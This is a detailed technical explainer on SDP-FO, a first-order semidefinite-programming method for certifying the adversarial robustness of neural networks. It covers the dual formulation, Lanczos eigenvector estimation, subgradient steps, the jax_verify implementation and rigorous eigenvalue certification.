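| 0 | 0 | (1.5, 0.5, 1) | 0 | 1.5 |
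| 1 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | ¼ | (0.5, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |

In the first two rows, the Lagrangian contains no information about the ReLU. The second row uses the best κ for H = 0. Its bound of 1.5 is the value of φ at x = −1, z = 1, a combination the network cannot produce.

Setting γ = 1 rules out this combination. In the third row, M has eigenvalues of about 0.5, 0.35 and −2.85. Since κ is zero, λ_min is the negative of the largest eigenvalue. The repair adds 0.5 to each of the three entries of κ, and the bound is ½ × 1.5 = 0.75. The fourth row has the same λ but raises only κ₀ and κ₁, because the entry for z does not need to be raised. This removes the excess of 0.25 from the bound.

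The last row reaches the same bound with δ = ¼ in place of κ₁. The matrix is

diag(κ) − M = ½wwᵀ, with w = (1, 1, −2),

and a matrix of this form is always positive semidefinite. The bound is c + ½Σκᵢ = ¼ + ¼ = ½. Written out, the certificate is the identity

L = ½ − ¼(1 + x − 2z)².

For the values the network can produce, z(z − x) = 0 and x² ≤ 1, so φ ≤ L ≤ ½. The square vanishes at both points where φ reaches its maximum, as it must if the bound is exact. With γ = 1 and κ₁ = κ₂ = 0, δ cannot be smaller, because the block of the matrix for x and z is positive semidefinite only if δ ≥ γ/4.

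The same formula gives a finite bound for the earlier example, in which φ = z and the weights 1 and ¼ on these two constraints made the Lagrangian unbounded. With κ = 0, the largest eigenvalue of M is about 0.595, so the bound is ¼ + 1.5 × 0.595, or about 1.14, which is reasonably close to the true maximum of 1.

### Why the optimum matches the 2018 relaxation

To prove that the smallest value of f equals the optimum of the 2018 SDP, Dathathri and colleagues compare both problems with a third.

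Fix λ and consider the problem of maximising c + ½⟨M, X⟩ over positive semidefinite matrices X whose diagonal entries are at most 1. Its dual is to minimise c + ½Σκᵢ subject to κ ≥ 0 and diag(κ) − M ⪰ 0. The two optimal values are equal, because X = ½I, half the identity matrix, satisfies every constraint with room to spare. The eigenvalue repair does not change the minimum either. It leaves admissible pairs alone and gives every other pair the value of an admissible one. So

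min over λ, κ of f = min over λ of max over X of c(λ) + ½⟨M(λ), X⟩.

For the 2018 SDP, we keep the constraints that P ⪰ 0, its top-left entry is 1 and its diagonal entries are at most 1, and move the rest into a Lagrangian. This Lagrangian is again c + ½⟨M, P⟩ because P stands for vvᵀ. The only difference is that the top-left entry of X can be smaller than 1, while that of P is fixed at 1. Raising the entry of X to 1 keeps X positive semidefinite and doesn't change the objective, since the top-left entry of M is zero. The two inner maximisations therefore have the same optimal value.

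Minimising over λ recovers the SDP optimum. Dathathri and colleagues justify this by strong duality, which often requires a strictly feasible matrix, and the SDPs for deep networks tend not to have one. The diagonal limits are enough instead, because they force every entry of P to lie between −1 and 1. For a bounded, closed, convex set of matrices, a minimax theorem allows the minimum over λ and the maximum over P to be swapped. Any P that violates a constraint then has value minus infinity, and the maximum over the rest is the 2018 optimum. The equality therefore holds even without a strictly feasible matrix, but there may then be no finite λ that attains the minimum, in which case the solver can approach the optimum but never reach it.

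The match requires the same l and u in both forms, and tighter limits tighten both. It also depends on the ReLU product, which is an equality in the 2018 relaxation and an inequality in SDP-FO. This makes no difference with one hidden layer and no limits on its outputs, because the diagonal entries for z in any matrix that satisfies the inequality can be raised until equality holds, and the matrix stays positive semidefinite. In a deeper network, the limits on hidden activations may block the increase, so the equality can be tighter. To keep the equality, γ must be allowed to take either sign. The documentation of the authors' code, jax_verify's *SDP Verification*, describes a setting for this that specifies which multipliers must be non-negative.

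### The older maximum-eigenvalue form

Turning the dual of an SDP into an eigenvalue problem was not new in 2020. Helmberg and Rendl (1997), in *A Spectral Bundle Method for Semidefinite Programming*, used it for large problems from combinatorics. They considered SDPs of the form

maximise ⟨C, X⟩ subject to ⟨Aₖ, X⟩ = bₖ for every k, and X ⪰ 0,

in which all feasible matrices have the same trace, or sum of diagonal entries. Call this trace a. The dual is then

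minimise a·λ_max(C − Σₖ yₖAₖ) + Σₖ bₖyₖ,

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue and y may be any vector. The reason is that the largest value of ⟨S, X⟩ over positive semidefinite matrices of trace a is a times the largest eigenvalue of S. Helmberg, Overton and Rendl (2014), in *The spectral bundle method with second-order information*, give a simple test for a fixed trace: it is enough that some weighted sum of the matrices Aₖ equals the identity. The relaxation of MAXCUT passes, because its constraints set every diagonal entry to 1.

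The original method handled only equality constraints. In *A Spectral Bundle Method with Bounds*, Helmberg and Kiwiel (1999) extended it to inequalities, whose multipliers must be non-negative. The resulting problem has an eigenvalue objective and only sign constraints, as in SDP-FO.

The verification SDP does not have a fixed trace, since its diagonal entries stand for squared activations and these vary. *Revisiting Spectral Bundle Methods* (2020) gives a form that does not need one. It replaces a·λ_max with α·max(λ_max, 0), where α is larger than the trace of any optimal solution. A number that is too small could make the bound invalid, so α cannot be a guess. Scaling the activations settles the matter: N + 1 diagonal entries of at most 1 have a sum of at most N + 1. With the factor ½ from the definition of M, the bound becomes

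c(λ) + ½(N + 1)·max(λ_max(M), 0),

which is exactly f(λ, κ) with κ = 0.

With κ, we can raise some diagonal entries and not others. In the one-neuron example, this reduced the bound from 0.75 to 0.5 at the same λ. The difference can be far greater in a large network. Suppose N is 10,000, every λ is zero, and φ gives the same weight t > 0 to each of 100 neurons in the last hidden layer. Then g has 100 entries equal to t (ignoring the scaling), and the largest eigenvalue of M is the length of g, which is 10t. Leaving c aside, the form without κ gives a bound of about 50,000t, against 100t with the best κ. Dathathri and colleagues describe the same effect during optimisation, where any positive eigenvalue of M causes a large spike in the objective if κ is not used.

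This device, too, had a precedent. In *Certified Defenses*, Raghunathan and colleagues bounded their one-hidden-layer relaxation by

D·max(λ_max(M − diag(κ)), 0) + Σ max(κᵢ, 0),

where D is the number of rows of their matrix M. For non-negative κ, this is the same repair with a different M. They optimised κ together with the network's weights during training, so every training step came with a valid bound on the damage an attack could do. The resulting MNIST network misclassified 4.2% of unaltered test images, and the certificate guaranteed that no attack with ε = 0.1 could raise the error above 35%. Their M depends only on the weights, so one κ for each pair of classes serves every image. In SDP-FO, M also depends on the activation bounds around a particular image, and the solver must find new multipliers for each image and each wrong class.

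One reviewer of the NeurIPS submission by Dathathri and colleagues objected that the main proposition was just a Lagrangian reformulation of the 2018 SDP, and that first-order methods for SDPs were well established. The reviewer raised the score after reading the reply to the review. The objection is fair as a description of the mathematics, and the published paper says that its formulation closely follows Helmberg and Rendl. The paper's own contribution is mostly a way to evaluate the bound for a neural network without storing M.

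The kinks in f can also be smoothed. Nesterov (2006), in *Smoothing Technique and its Applications in Semidefinite Optimization*, replaced the largest eigenvalue with a smooth approximation and proved that the number of steps then grows only in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is here the required accuracy. jax_verify has a related option, off by default, that averages over several eigenvalues instead of using only the extreme one.

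κ helps during optimization, but all its entries except κ₀ are unnecessary at the optimum. In any admissible pair, we can set κᵢ to zero for some activation i and raise the matching δᵢ by κᵢ/2. This lowers the i-th diagonal entry of M by κᵢ, so diag(κ) − M stays the same. It also raises c by κᵢ/2, which exactly offsets the decrease in ½Σκᵢ. The last two rows of the one-neuron table differ by such an exchange, with κ₁ = ½ traded for δ = ¼. Some best solution, or a sequence approaching the optimum if no best solution exists, therefore has κ₁ to κ_N all equal to zero. The code has one setting that adds a penalty on these entries and another that fixes them at zero after a chosen number of steps. Dathathri and colleagues report that both occasionally improve the final bound.

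## Running the iteration without storing the matrix

SDP-FO minimises f by repeating a short cycle. It finds the lowest eigenvector of the matrix

A = diag(κ) − M(λ),

uses it to work out how each multiplier should change, makes the change, and sets any negative multiplier to zero. None of this requires the entries of A. The eigenvector routine needs only products of A with vectors, and each product takes a few passes through the network.

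Algorithm 1 in the paper by Dathathri and colleagues has six steps:

1. Propagate the input limits through the network to get limits l and u for every activation.
2. Set λ to zero and give κ its best value for that λ.
3. Estimate the lowest eigenvector v of A with the Lanczos method.
4. Compute f from v, and keep the value if it is the lowest so far.
5. Compute a subgradient of f and pass it to an optimiser, which updates λ and κ.
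6. Set negative entries of λ and κ to zero, and return to step 3.

After a preset number of rounds, the algorithm returns the lowest value. The values in step 4 are estimates because v is approximate, so the reported bound comes from a separate, exact eigenvalue computation.

### Limits and starting values

The simplest way to carry out step 1 is interval arithmetic. If a layer's inputs have midpoints m and half-widths r, the weighted sums Wx + b have midpoints Wm + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Applying ReLU to both ends of each interval gives the limits for the next layer. CROWN, a family of methods that passes linear functions through the layers instead of intervals, gives tighter limits but takes more computation. The solver computes the limits once and keeps them fixed. The hidden-layer limits do not depend on which wrong class is being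 checked, so all nine specifications for an image can share them.

Step 2 sets κᵢ = |gᵢ| for each activation and κ₀ = Σ|gᵢ|, which is the best choice when H = 0. For a linear φ, every later improvement on the resulting starting bound comes from the ReLU constraints. For a quadratic φ, H is nonzero and these values are no longer optimal, but the eigenvalue repair still makes the starting bound valid.

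### Multiplying by a matrix that is never built

Split a vector v into its first entry v₀ and the rest, v₁, which has one entry per activation. From the definition of M,

Av = κ ⊙ v − ( gᵀv₁ ; v₀g + Hv₁ ).

So a product with A requires g and the product Hv₁. Both come from the Lagrangian L, which a programmer can write as an ordinary function of the activations that applies each layer's weights and then adds up the constraint terms. Software for training neural networks can differentiate this function automatically. It computes the whole gradient in one backward pass, which takes about as much computation as evaluating the function.

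Since L is quadratic, its gradient at x is g + Hx, which equals g at x = 0. To compute the other product, Hv₁, the solver takes the gradient once, forms the scalar v₁ᵀ∇L(x), and differentiates it with respect to x. This is called a Hessian-vector product because H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Dathathri and colleagues estimate that it takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary forward and backward pass.

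Writing out the product for two neighbouring layers shows where the passes come from. Let p and q be the parts of v₁ that belong to x and z, where z = ReLU(Wx + b). Before scaling, the constraints between the two layers and the limits on x contribute

- γ ⊙ (Wp) − 2γ ⊙ q to the entries for z,
- Wᵀ(γ ⊙ q) − 2δ ⊙ p to the entries for x.

Multiplying by W sends p forward through the layer, and multiplying by Wᵀ sends γ ⊙ q backward. The scaling to [−1, 1] only multiplies each entry by its half-width r before and after. In a convolutional layer, which slides one small set of weights across the image, W and Wᵀ are convolutions, so even W doesn't have to be stored as a full matrix.

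### The Lanczos method

The Lanczos method estimates the lowest eigenvector from k such products. It builds a list of perpendicular unit vectors q₁, q₂, …, starting from a random one. At step i it does the following:

1. Compute w = Aqᵢ.
2. Subtract eᵢ₋₁qᵢ₋₁ from w, except at the first step, where there is no earlier vector.
3. Record aᵢ = wᵀqᵢ and subtract aᵢqᵢ from w.
4. Subtract whatever components w still has along q₁ to qᵢ.
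5. Record the length of w as eᵢ, and set qᵢ₊₁ = w/eᵢ.

The numbers aᵢ and eᵢ define a small k×k matrix T, with a₁ to aₖ on the diagonal, e₁ to eₖ₋₁ directly above and below it, and zeros elsewhere. T describes how A acts within the space spanned by the vectors qᵢ. A standard routine finds the eigenvector of T with the lowest eigenvalue. The estimate of v is the sum of q₁ to qₖ, weighted by the entries of that eigenvector.

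With exact arithmetic, item 4 would be unnecessary because w would already be perpendicular to the earlier vectors. Rounding errors gradually destroy this property, and T then acquires spurious copies of eigenvalues. The correction requires keeping all k vectors in memory, so memory use is proportional to Nk. For 10,000 activations and k = 200, the vectors hold 2 million numbers, or 8 megabytes in single precision. The full matrix would take 400 megabytes. A graphics card could hold that, so at this size the larger benefit is speed. A changes after every update, so a solver that stored it would have to rebuild it each time and then multiply by all 100 million entries 200 times. At 100,000 activations, the matrix would take 40 gigabytes, compared with 80 megabytes for the vectors.

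The one-neuron example, with φ = z − x/2 and z = ReLU(x), is small enough to follow by hand. At γ = 1 and all other multipliers zero, where the bound is 0.75,

| A | 1 | x | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | ½ | −1 |
| **x** | ½ | 0 | −1 |
| **z** | −1 | −1 | 2 |

Suppose the iteration starts from q₁ = (1, 0, 0) instead of a random vector. Then a₁ = 0, so the first estimate of the lowest eigenvalue is 0. The next vector is q₂ = (0, 1, −2)/√5, with e₁ = 1.118 and a₂ = 2.4, and the lowest eigenvalue of T is now −0.44. The third step gives the exact value, −0.5, because three perpendicular vectors span the whole space.

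The Lanczos estimates approach the lowest eigenvalue from above, because that eigenvalue is the minimum of vᵀAv over all unit vectors and Lanczos minimises over only some of them. Stopping after two steps would therefore give a bound of 1.5 × 0.44 = 0.66, which is lower than these multipliers justify.

Dathathri and colleagues found that k could be far smaller than N. On one of their convolutional networks, 200 Lanczos iterations took about 0.1 seconds. They describe each step of SDP-FO as a constant number of forward and backward passes, which is correct about scaling, but with k = 200 the constant is in the hundreds.

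### From eigenvector to subgradient

When λ_min is negative or zero and κ is non-negative, f can be written as a maximum:

f = max over unit vectors v of c(λ) + ½Σκᵢ − ½(N + 1)vᵀAv.

For any fixed v, the expression after "of" is linear in the multipliers, apart from a constant, so its graph is a plane. The graph of f is the upper envelope of all these planes. At the current multipliers, the plane for the lowest eigenvector touches the graph, and everywhere else it lies on or below it. Its slope s is called a subgradient, which means that

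f(new point) ≥ f(current point) + s · (new point − current point).

Danskin's theorem is the general version of this argument. The derivative of a maximum is the derivative of the expression being maximised, with the maximiser held fixed. The solver can therefore treat v as a constant and get every component of s from one more backward pass. This avoids differentiating through the Lanczos iterations, which would require storing their intermediate results.

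The theorem also explains why an approximate eigenvector v is good enough for choosing a direction. The plane for v still lies below f everywhere, but at the current point it is lower than f by ½(N + 1) times the eigenvalue error instead of touching it.

Let y be v scaled to length √(N + 1). The component of s for a constraint hₖ ≤ 0 is the derivative of f with respect to that constraint's multiplier. It equals −hₖ(y), where any linear terms in hₖ are multiplied by y₀. A downhill step therefore raises the multiplier if y violates the constraint and lowers it if y satisfies the constraint strictly. For κᵢ the derivative is ½(1 − yᵢ²), so κᵢ rises when yᵢ lies outside [−1, 1].

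In the one-neuron example, SDP-FO starts with λ = 0 and κ = (1.5, 0.5, 1), where the bound is 1.5. At this point y = (1, −1, 1), which represents x = −1 and z = 1. This impossible combination makes the starting bound loose. It violates z(z − x) ≤ 0 by 2, so the derivative with respect to γ is −2, and the first step raises γ.

A step of size 0.1 takes γ to 0.2 but leaves f at 1.5. The lowest eigenvalue has risen to 0.216, but f counts only negative eigenvalues, so f will not fall until later steps reduce κ. The printed Algorithm 1 omits this cut-off and subtracts λ_min from κ even when λ_min is positive. This is also valid, because lowering every κᵢ by 0.216 leaves the matrix positive semidefinite. With the missing factor of ½ restored, Algorithm 1 would reduce the bound to 1.18 immediately.

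### One step, and one step too far

Now take the point with γ = 1 and a bound of 0.75. The lowest eigenvector is (1, −1, 0)/√2, so y₀² and the square of the entry for x are both 1.5, and the entry for z is zero. The derivatives are

- for δ, the multiplier on x² ≤ 1: −(1.5 − 1) = −0.5,
- for κ₀ and κ₁: ½(1 − 1.5) = −0.25,
- for κ₂: ½(1 − 0) = 0.5,
- for γ: 0, because z(z − x) = 0.

A step of size η subtracts η times each derivative from its variable. With η = 0.1, δ becomes 0.05, κ₀ and κ₁ become 0.025, and κ₂ becomes −0.05, which the projection resets to zero. The bound falls to 0.732. The table compares this step with longer ones and with changes to δ alone.

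| Change | δ | κ | λ_min | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | −0.500 | 0.750 |
| Full step, η = 0.1 | 0.05 | (0.025, 0.025, 0) | −0.438 | 0.732 |
| Full step, η = 0.2 | 0.10 | (0.05, 0.05, 0) | −0.397 | 0.746 |
| Full step, η = 0.3 | 0.15 | (0.075, 0.075, 0) | −0.366 | 0.775 |
| δ only | 0.05 | (0, 0, 0) | −0.462 | 0.744 |
| δ only | 0.10 | (0, 0, 0) | −0.444 | 0.766 |

Raising δ alone to 0.1 increases the bound to 0.766, whereas a constant slope of −0.5 would have reduced it to 0.70. Each unit of δ always adds 1 to c, but its effect on λ_min weakens as the eigenvector turns away from x. After the full step with η = 0.1, the derivative for δ is +0.25, so the next step partly reverses the increase in δ. It also raises κ₀ and γ, and the bound falls to 0.717.

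A subgradient step can therefore make the bound worse. What it does guarantee, if η is small enough, is that the multipliers move closer to the best ones. If f* is the optimum, it is enough that

η < 2(f − f*)/‖s‖²,

where ‖s‖² is the sum of the squared derivatives. Here f − f* is 0.25 and ‖s‖² is 0.625, so any step shorter than 0.8 helps in this sense. The step with η = 0.3 raises the bound, yet it shortens the distance to the optimal multipliers from 0.56 to 0.44. As f approaches f*, the permitted step shrinks to zero, so the step size has to shrink during the run. Because the value can rise along the way, the algorithm keeps the lowest one.

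### When the lowest eigenvalue is repeated

At the optimum of the example, with γ = 1, δ = ¼ and κ₀ = ½, A equals ½wwᵀ with w = (1, 1, −2). Every vector perpendicular to w is an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero. Two of them, (1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), correspond to the two points where φ reaches its maximum, which are x = −1 with z = 0 and x = 1 with z = 1.

Any of these eigenvectors gives a valid subgradient, as Dathathri and colleagues note, but some are more useful than others. With (1, 1, 1), the derivatives for γ, δ and all three entries of κ are zero, which confirms that the bound cannot improve. With (1, −1, 0), the derivatives are the same as at the 0.75 point, so a step of size 0.1 would leave the optimum and raise the bound from 0.5 to 0.575. The solver cannot control which of these vectors an eigenvector routine returns.

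Repeated eigenvalues are normal near the optimum. If optimal multipliers exist, the product of A with the optimal matrix P is zero, so zero must be an eigenvalue of A at least as many times as the rank of P. The lowest eigenvalue is therefore repeated unless P has rank one, in which case the relaxation is exact. When it is repeated, usually no single eigenvector gives a zero subgradient, but a weighted mixture does. A method that uses one eigenvector at a time jumps between the planes that meet at the optimum, which slows progress.

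Spectral bundle methods address this by keeping information from several eigenvectors and minimising over all of it at once. *Fast, Scalable, Warm-Start Semidefinite Programming* (2023) provides one for general SDPs, written in JAX, the Python library that SDP-FO also uses. It reports that starting from the solution of a related problem can make the solver more than 100 times faster, which could help with nine specifications that differ only in the wrong class. Dathathri and colleagues used simple subgradient steps and left these refinements to future work.

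### Choosing the step sizes

A projected subgradient method with suitably shrinking steps converges to the optimum, but using one step size for all multipliers works poorly. On an adversarially trained, fully connected MNIST network, Dathathri and colleagues saw derivatives of around 1,000 for the multipliers γ of the quadratic ReLU constraints, and final values of around 0.01. With a step size of 0.001, one plain subgradient step would move γ by about 1, a hundred times its final value.

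Derivatives of this size are not surprising, because the vector y has squared length N + 1, which is 1,135 for this network. If the eigenvector is concentrated on a few neurons, the squares of their entries can be in the hundreds, and so can the violations of quadratic constraints. Violations of linear constraints grow more slowly.

The experiments therefore used Adam and RMSProp, two optimisers common in neural network training. Both divide each derivative by a running average of its recent size, so every variable moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, whatever the size of its derivative. Adam also averages the derivatives over recent steps, which damps reversals like the one in δ. At a learning rate of 0.001, γ would still move by about a tenth of its final value per step. Reducing γ's learning rate tenfold made the optimisation much more stable for fully connected networks, though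 the bounds were meaningful without the change, and convolutional networks did not need it.

| Network | Optimiser | Maximum steps | Initial rate | Initial rate for γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Adam | 15,000 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | RMSProp | 60,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | RMSProp | 150,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. In every case, the learning rate was cut by a factor of ten twice during the run. This only roughly follows the shrinking steps in the convergence theory and does not carry the same guarantee. The final bound can be looser as a result, but it is still valid.

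The closed-form start matters more with these optimisers than it would with plain steps. If κ₀ should be 5 and the optimiser moves it by 0.001 at a time, reaching it from zero would take about 5,000 steps. κ₀ is also on a different scale from the other entries, since it starts at their sum. That may be why a separate learning rate for κ₀ helped on some architectures.

The remaining entries of κ help most in the early steps, so the optional settings that push them to zero are best applied later, once λ can replace those entries.

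### Using jax_verify

The implementation is part of jax_verify, and its core is about 100 lines long. The documentation lists two main functions. `dual_fun` computes f for given multipliers, and applying automatic differentiation to it gives a subgradient. `solve_sdp_dual_simple` runs the whole loop. A longer version, `solve_sdp_dual`, has more settings, but its interface may change.

By default, the simple solver takes 10,000 steps with 100 Lanczos iterations each, while the longer version uses 30 per step. Both also compute an exact eigendecomposition every 1,000 steps to report progress. On a large convolutional network, where each decomposition takes about five minutes, the ten progress checks and the final one would add about 55 minutes. Checking less often avoids most of this.

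A user describes a verification problem with four items:

- the limits l and u for the activations,
- a function that takes the multipliers and returns the Lagrangian as a function of the activations,
- the shape of each group of multipliers,
- a label for each group, saying whether it must be non-negative.

Users don't have to derive c, g or H by hand. DeepMind's published code includes an example for an image-generating network. The example keeps the ReLU terms from the classifier and replaces the difference of class scores with the squared distance between the original and generated images. Another part of the code builds the Lagrangian from a ReLU network written in JAX, including networks with branches, provided that φ is linear.

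The user must ensure that each constraint term enters the Lagrangian with the sign that makes it non-negative when the constraint holds, as the built-in ReLU terms do. The user must also ensure that the Lagrangian is quadratic. The solver evaluates c, g and H at a single point, so it would ignore a cubic term without warning, and the resulting bound could be false.

Several details of the code can catch a user out:

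- The documentation gives the simple solver's default learning rate for Adam as 0.001, but the code sets it to 1,000. Passing an optimiser explicitly avoids the problem.
- The longer version has a schedule for reducing the learning rate, but the default reduction factor is 1, so the rate stays constant.
- Both solvers return the bound at the last step, not the lowest one. The longer version also saves the multipliers with the lowest estimated value, and the user can pass these to `dual_fun` for an exact evaluation. The simple version saves only the number.
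- The penalty on κ is a fixed amount that the code subtracts after each step, independent of the learning rate. A penalty of 0.001 is therefore as strong as a full Adam step at the usual rate.
- The built-in ReLU constraint is the equality from the 2018 relaxation, so the code lets γ become negative.

*jax_verify* can also supply the activation limits, since it includes interval propagation and several versions of CROWN. The package is easy to install, and PyPI lists version 1.0. However, Google DeepMind's repository has been read-only since October 2024, so users will have to make any fixes themselves. The documentation recommends copying the SDP directory into one's own project, and anyone who does so will probably have to use an older version of JAX or make minor repairs.

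## Turning an approximate run into a certificate

A finished run of SDP-FO produces a set of multipliers and an estimate of the bound they give. Any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound, so they can be used as they are. The estimate needs further work because it relies on an approximate eigenvalue, whose error makes the bound look better than it is.

### How far off the estimate can be

Lanczos estimates never fall below λ_min. Tropp (2021) states this for the whole family of methods in *Randomized Block Krylov Methods for Approximating Extreme Eigenvalues*. Suppose λ_min is −0.00003 and Lanczos returns −0.00002. The repair then adds 0.00002 to each entry of κ when it should add 0.00003, so the repaired matrix still has a negative eigenvalue and weak duality no longer guarantees the reported number.

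The repair multiplies any such error by ½(N + 1), so with 10,000 activations, an error of 10⁻⁵ can move the bound by about 0.05. If a run returns −0.03, the true bound may therefore be +0.02, in which case the multipliers don't prove the property.

Dathathri and colleagues compared the Lanczos bound with the exact one on CNN-A-Mix, a convolutional CIFAR-10 network with about 10,000 activations, trained on ordinary and adversarial images. The two bounds differed by 0.14 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.07, which corresponds to an eigenvalue error of about 3 × 10⁻⁵. The average gap between the verified bound and the value that PGD reached was 0.60, so the Lanczos error is modest by comparison, but it is large enough to change the verdict on borderline images.

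Keeping the lowest value of the run probably makes the error worse, because the lowest of thousands of estimates is likely to come from a step with a larger than average Lanczos error. It therefore makes sense to wait for some margin before running an exact check. On CNN-A-Mix, the mean error plus two standard deviations is 0.28, so −0.3 would be a reasonable threshold.

### The price of an exact eigenvalue

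For their final bounds, Dathathri and colleagues used a standard SciPy routine that decomposes the full matrix. On CNN-A-Mix this took 5 minutes, compared with 0.1 seconds for 200 Lanczos iterations. (They give 0.2 seconds elsewhere for a large convolutional network.) On the image-generating part of an autoencoder, it took 2 hours, compared with 0.2 seconds for Lanczos. Both networks have about 10,000 activations, and the paper does not explain why the second decomposition took so much longer. At 5 minutes per decomposition, checking all nine wrong classes takes 45 minutes per image.

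The paper's claim that memory grows only in proportion to N applies to the iteration, not to this last step, which needs the full matrix. At 10,000 activations, the matrix takes up 0.8 gigabytes in double precision. Multiplying A by a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere gives one column, so building all 10,001 columns would take about 5 seconds at the measured Lanczos speed. Decomposing the matrix takes 5 minutes, and that time grows as N³. At 100,000 activations, the matrix would take up 80 gigabytes, and decomposing it would take about three and a half days.

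Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that even one exact decomposition may be infeasible for larger models. They suggest using high-confidence error bounds for Lanczos instead, though they did not need them for their own networks.

### Guarantees from a random start

Lanczos can miss the lowest eigenvalue. If the starting vector is perpendicular to every eigenvector for that eigenvalue, then in exact arithmetic all later vectors are too. The usual convergence test checks that the residual Av − θv is small, where θ is the estimate. This would not reveal the miss, because a small residual shows only that some eigenvalue lies near θ.

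Parlett, Simon and Stringer (1982) discuss this problem, known as misconvergence, in *On estimating the largest eigenvalue with the Lanczos algorithm*. Van Dorsselaer, Hochstenbach and van der Vorst (1999) give an example in *Computing probabilistic bounds for extreme eigenvalues of symmetric matrices*. The two highest distinct eigenvalues of their 1,024-row matrix are about −49.2 and −19.7. The estimate of the highest eigenvalue stayed within 0.15 of −49.2 from step 37 to step 49 and moved to −19.7 only later.

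A random starting vector makes such failures unlikely. For a matrix with n rows and only positive eigenvalues, Kuczyński and Woźniakowski (1992) proved that k steps find the largest eigenvalue to within a fraction t of its value, except with probability at most

1.648 √n · e^(−(2k − 1)√t).

To apply this to the lowest eigenvalue of A, we use the matrix sI − A, where I is the identity and s is larger than every eigenvalue of A. The permitted error is then a fraction t of s − λ_min.

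This guarantee is far weaker than the method's typical performance. With n = 10,001, a spread of 1 and a failure probability of one in a million, the formula allows an eigenvalue error of about 0.002 after 200 steps, which moves the bound by 11. Reducing that shift to 0.05 takes about 3,000 steps. At the measured speed, the matrix products would take about 1.5 seconds, plus the time to keep the 3,000 vectors perpendicular. Storing the vectors would take 240 megabytes. This is still a good alternative to the full decomposition, but with a spread of 100, the formula requires 30,000 steps, three times the number of rows.

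Van Dorsselaer and colleagues get tighter limits from the numbers aᵢ and eᵢ that Lanczos records along the way. These define a polynomial pₖ such that the next Lanczos vector qₖ₊₁ equals pₖ(A)q₁. If γ is the component of q₁ along the lowest eigenvector, the corresponding component of qₖ₊₁ is γ·pₖ(λ_min). Since qₖ₊₁ has length 1,

|pₖ(λ_min)| ≤ 1/|γ|.

Below the lowest Lanczos estimate, |pₖ| rises steeply, so λ_min cannot be much lower than that estimate unless γ is tiny. For a random vector with 1,000 entries, |γ| is at least 0.0004 with 99% probability. The point where |pₖ| reaches 1/0.0004 = 2,500 is therefore a lower bound on λ_min with the same probability.

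In a test on a matrix with eigenvalues 1, 2, …, 1,000, Lanczos found the largest eigenvalue to within 0.1% after 48 steps. The new bound confirmed that accuracy after 97 steps, while a formula that uses no information from the run required 136.

All these probabilities assume that the starting vector is independent of the matrix. SDP-FO adjusts the multipliers to lower the Lanczos estimate, so if it reused one starting vector, the multipliers could become tuned to the directions that vector misses. The final check should draw a new vector after the multipliers are fixed. The failure probabilities also add up over a test set. With 500 images and nine specifications each, a risk of one in a million per check gives a total risk of at most 0.45%. Neither Tropp nor van Dorsselaer and colleagues account for rounding errors.

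### Factorising a shifted matrix

A certificate needs only a lower bound on λ_min, and testing a proposed bound takes less computation than finding all the eigenvalues. The test uses the Cholesky factorisation, which writes a matrix as RᵀR with R upper triangular. The algorithm takes one square root per row and fails if one of those roots would be of a negative number. In exact arithmetic, if it succeeds on A + sI, that matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so λ_min ≥ −s.

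A single factorisation can settle a specification. Let b = c + ½Σκᵢ be the bound before any repair, and suppose that it is negative. Raising every κᵢ by

s = −2b/(N + 1)

brings the bound to exactly zero. If A + sI passes the test, the raised κ satisfies the matrix condition and the property holds. With b = −0.3 and 10,000 activations, s is 6 × 10⁻⁵. The factorisation takes about N³/3 arithmetic operations, or 3 × 10¹¹ in this case, which a modern processor can do in seconds.

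Rump (2006), in *Verification of Positive Definiteness*, makes the test rigorous on a computer that rounds. He proves that if the diagonal is first lowered by a small safety margin, a successful run of the ordinary floating-point algorithm is a proof. A simple choice of margin is roughly

n · u · (sum of the diagonal entries),

where u is the largest relative rounding error of one operation, about 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision. If the diagonal entries average 1 and n is 10,001, the margin is about 10⁻⁸ and costs the bound less than 0.0001. In single precision, the same margin would cost about 30,000, so the final check has to use double precision. The entries of A also contain rounding errors, because the computer calculates them from the multipliers and weights. Rump covers these by increasing the margin by a limit on their combined size.

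The method works for much larger matrices when they are sparse. Rump verified one with 90,449 rows in 101 seconds on a 1.2 GHz laptop, and in all his timings the extra work beyond the factorisation was under 1%. The matrix A is partly sparse too, since it is zero wherever two activations belong to non-neighbouring layers. If the factorisation processes the layers in order and the row for the constant 1 last, these zero blocks stay zero in R. For 20 layers of 500 activations, R then has about 7 million entries instead of 50 million. The saving is much smaller for a network with only a few large layers.

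### Error bounds for any solver

Jansson, Chaykin and Keil, in *Rigorous Error Bounds for the Optimal Value in Semidefinite Programming*, start from the approximate output of any SDP solver. Their theorem needs a guaranteed lower limit −d on the lowest eigenvalue of the dual matrix (here A) and an upper limit p on the eigenvalues of every feasible P. In the notation used here, if d is positive, the corrected bound is

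c + ½Σκᵢ + ½(N + 1)·d·p.

Apart from the factor p, this closely resembles the SDP-FO repair, which adds ½(N + 1)·d. After scaling, the diagonal entries of P are at most 1, but its largest eigenvalue can be as high as N + 1, so using the general theorem directly could make the correction 10,001 times larger. SDP-FO avoids this by bounding the sum of the eigenvalues instead of each one separately.

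Jansson and colleagues also account for all rounding errors. They replace each input number with an interval that contains its true value and carry the intervals through the calculation. The software package VSDP (2020) uses this method to compute rigorous bounds in conic programming. Such a correction also suits output from MOSEK, which tolerates small constraint violations. Bounding the eigenvalues takes cubic time, which is negligible after an interior-point run but not after SDP-FO.

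Bounding λ_min with row sums is much faster. Gershgorin's theorem implies that λ_min is at least the smallest value, over all rows, of the diagonal entry minus the sum of the absolute values of the other entries. For a linear φ, one pass through the network with every weight replaced by its absolute value gives all the row sums, so memory use stays proportional to N.

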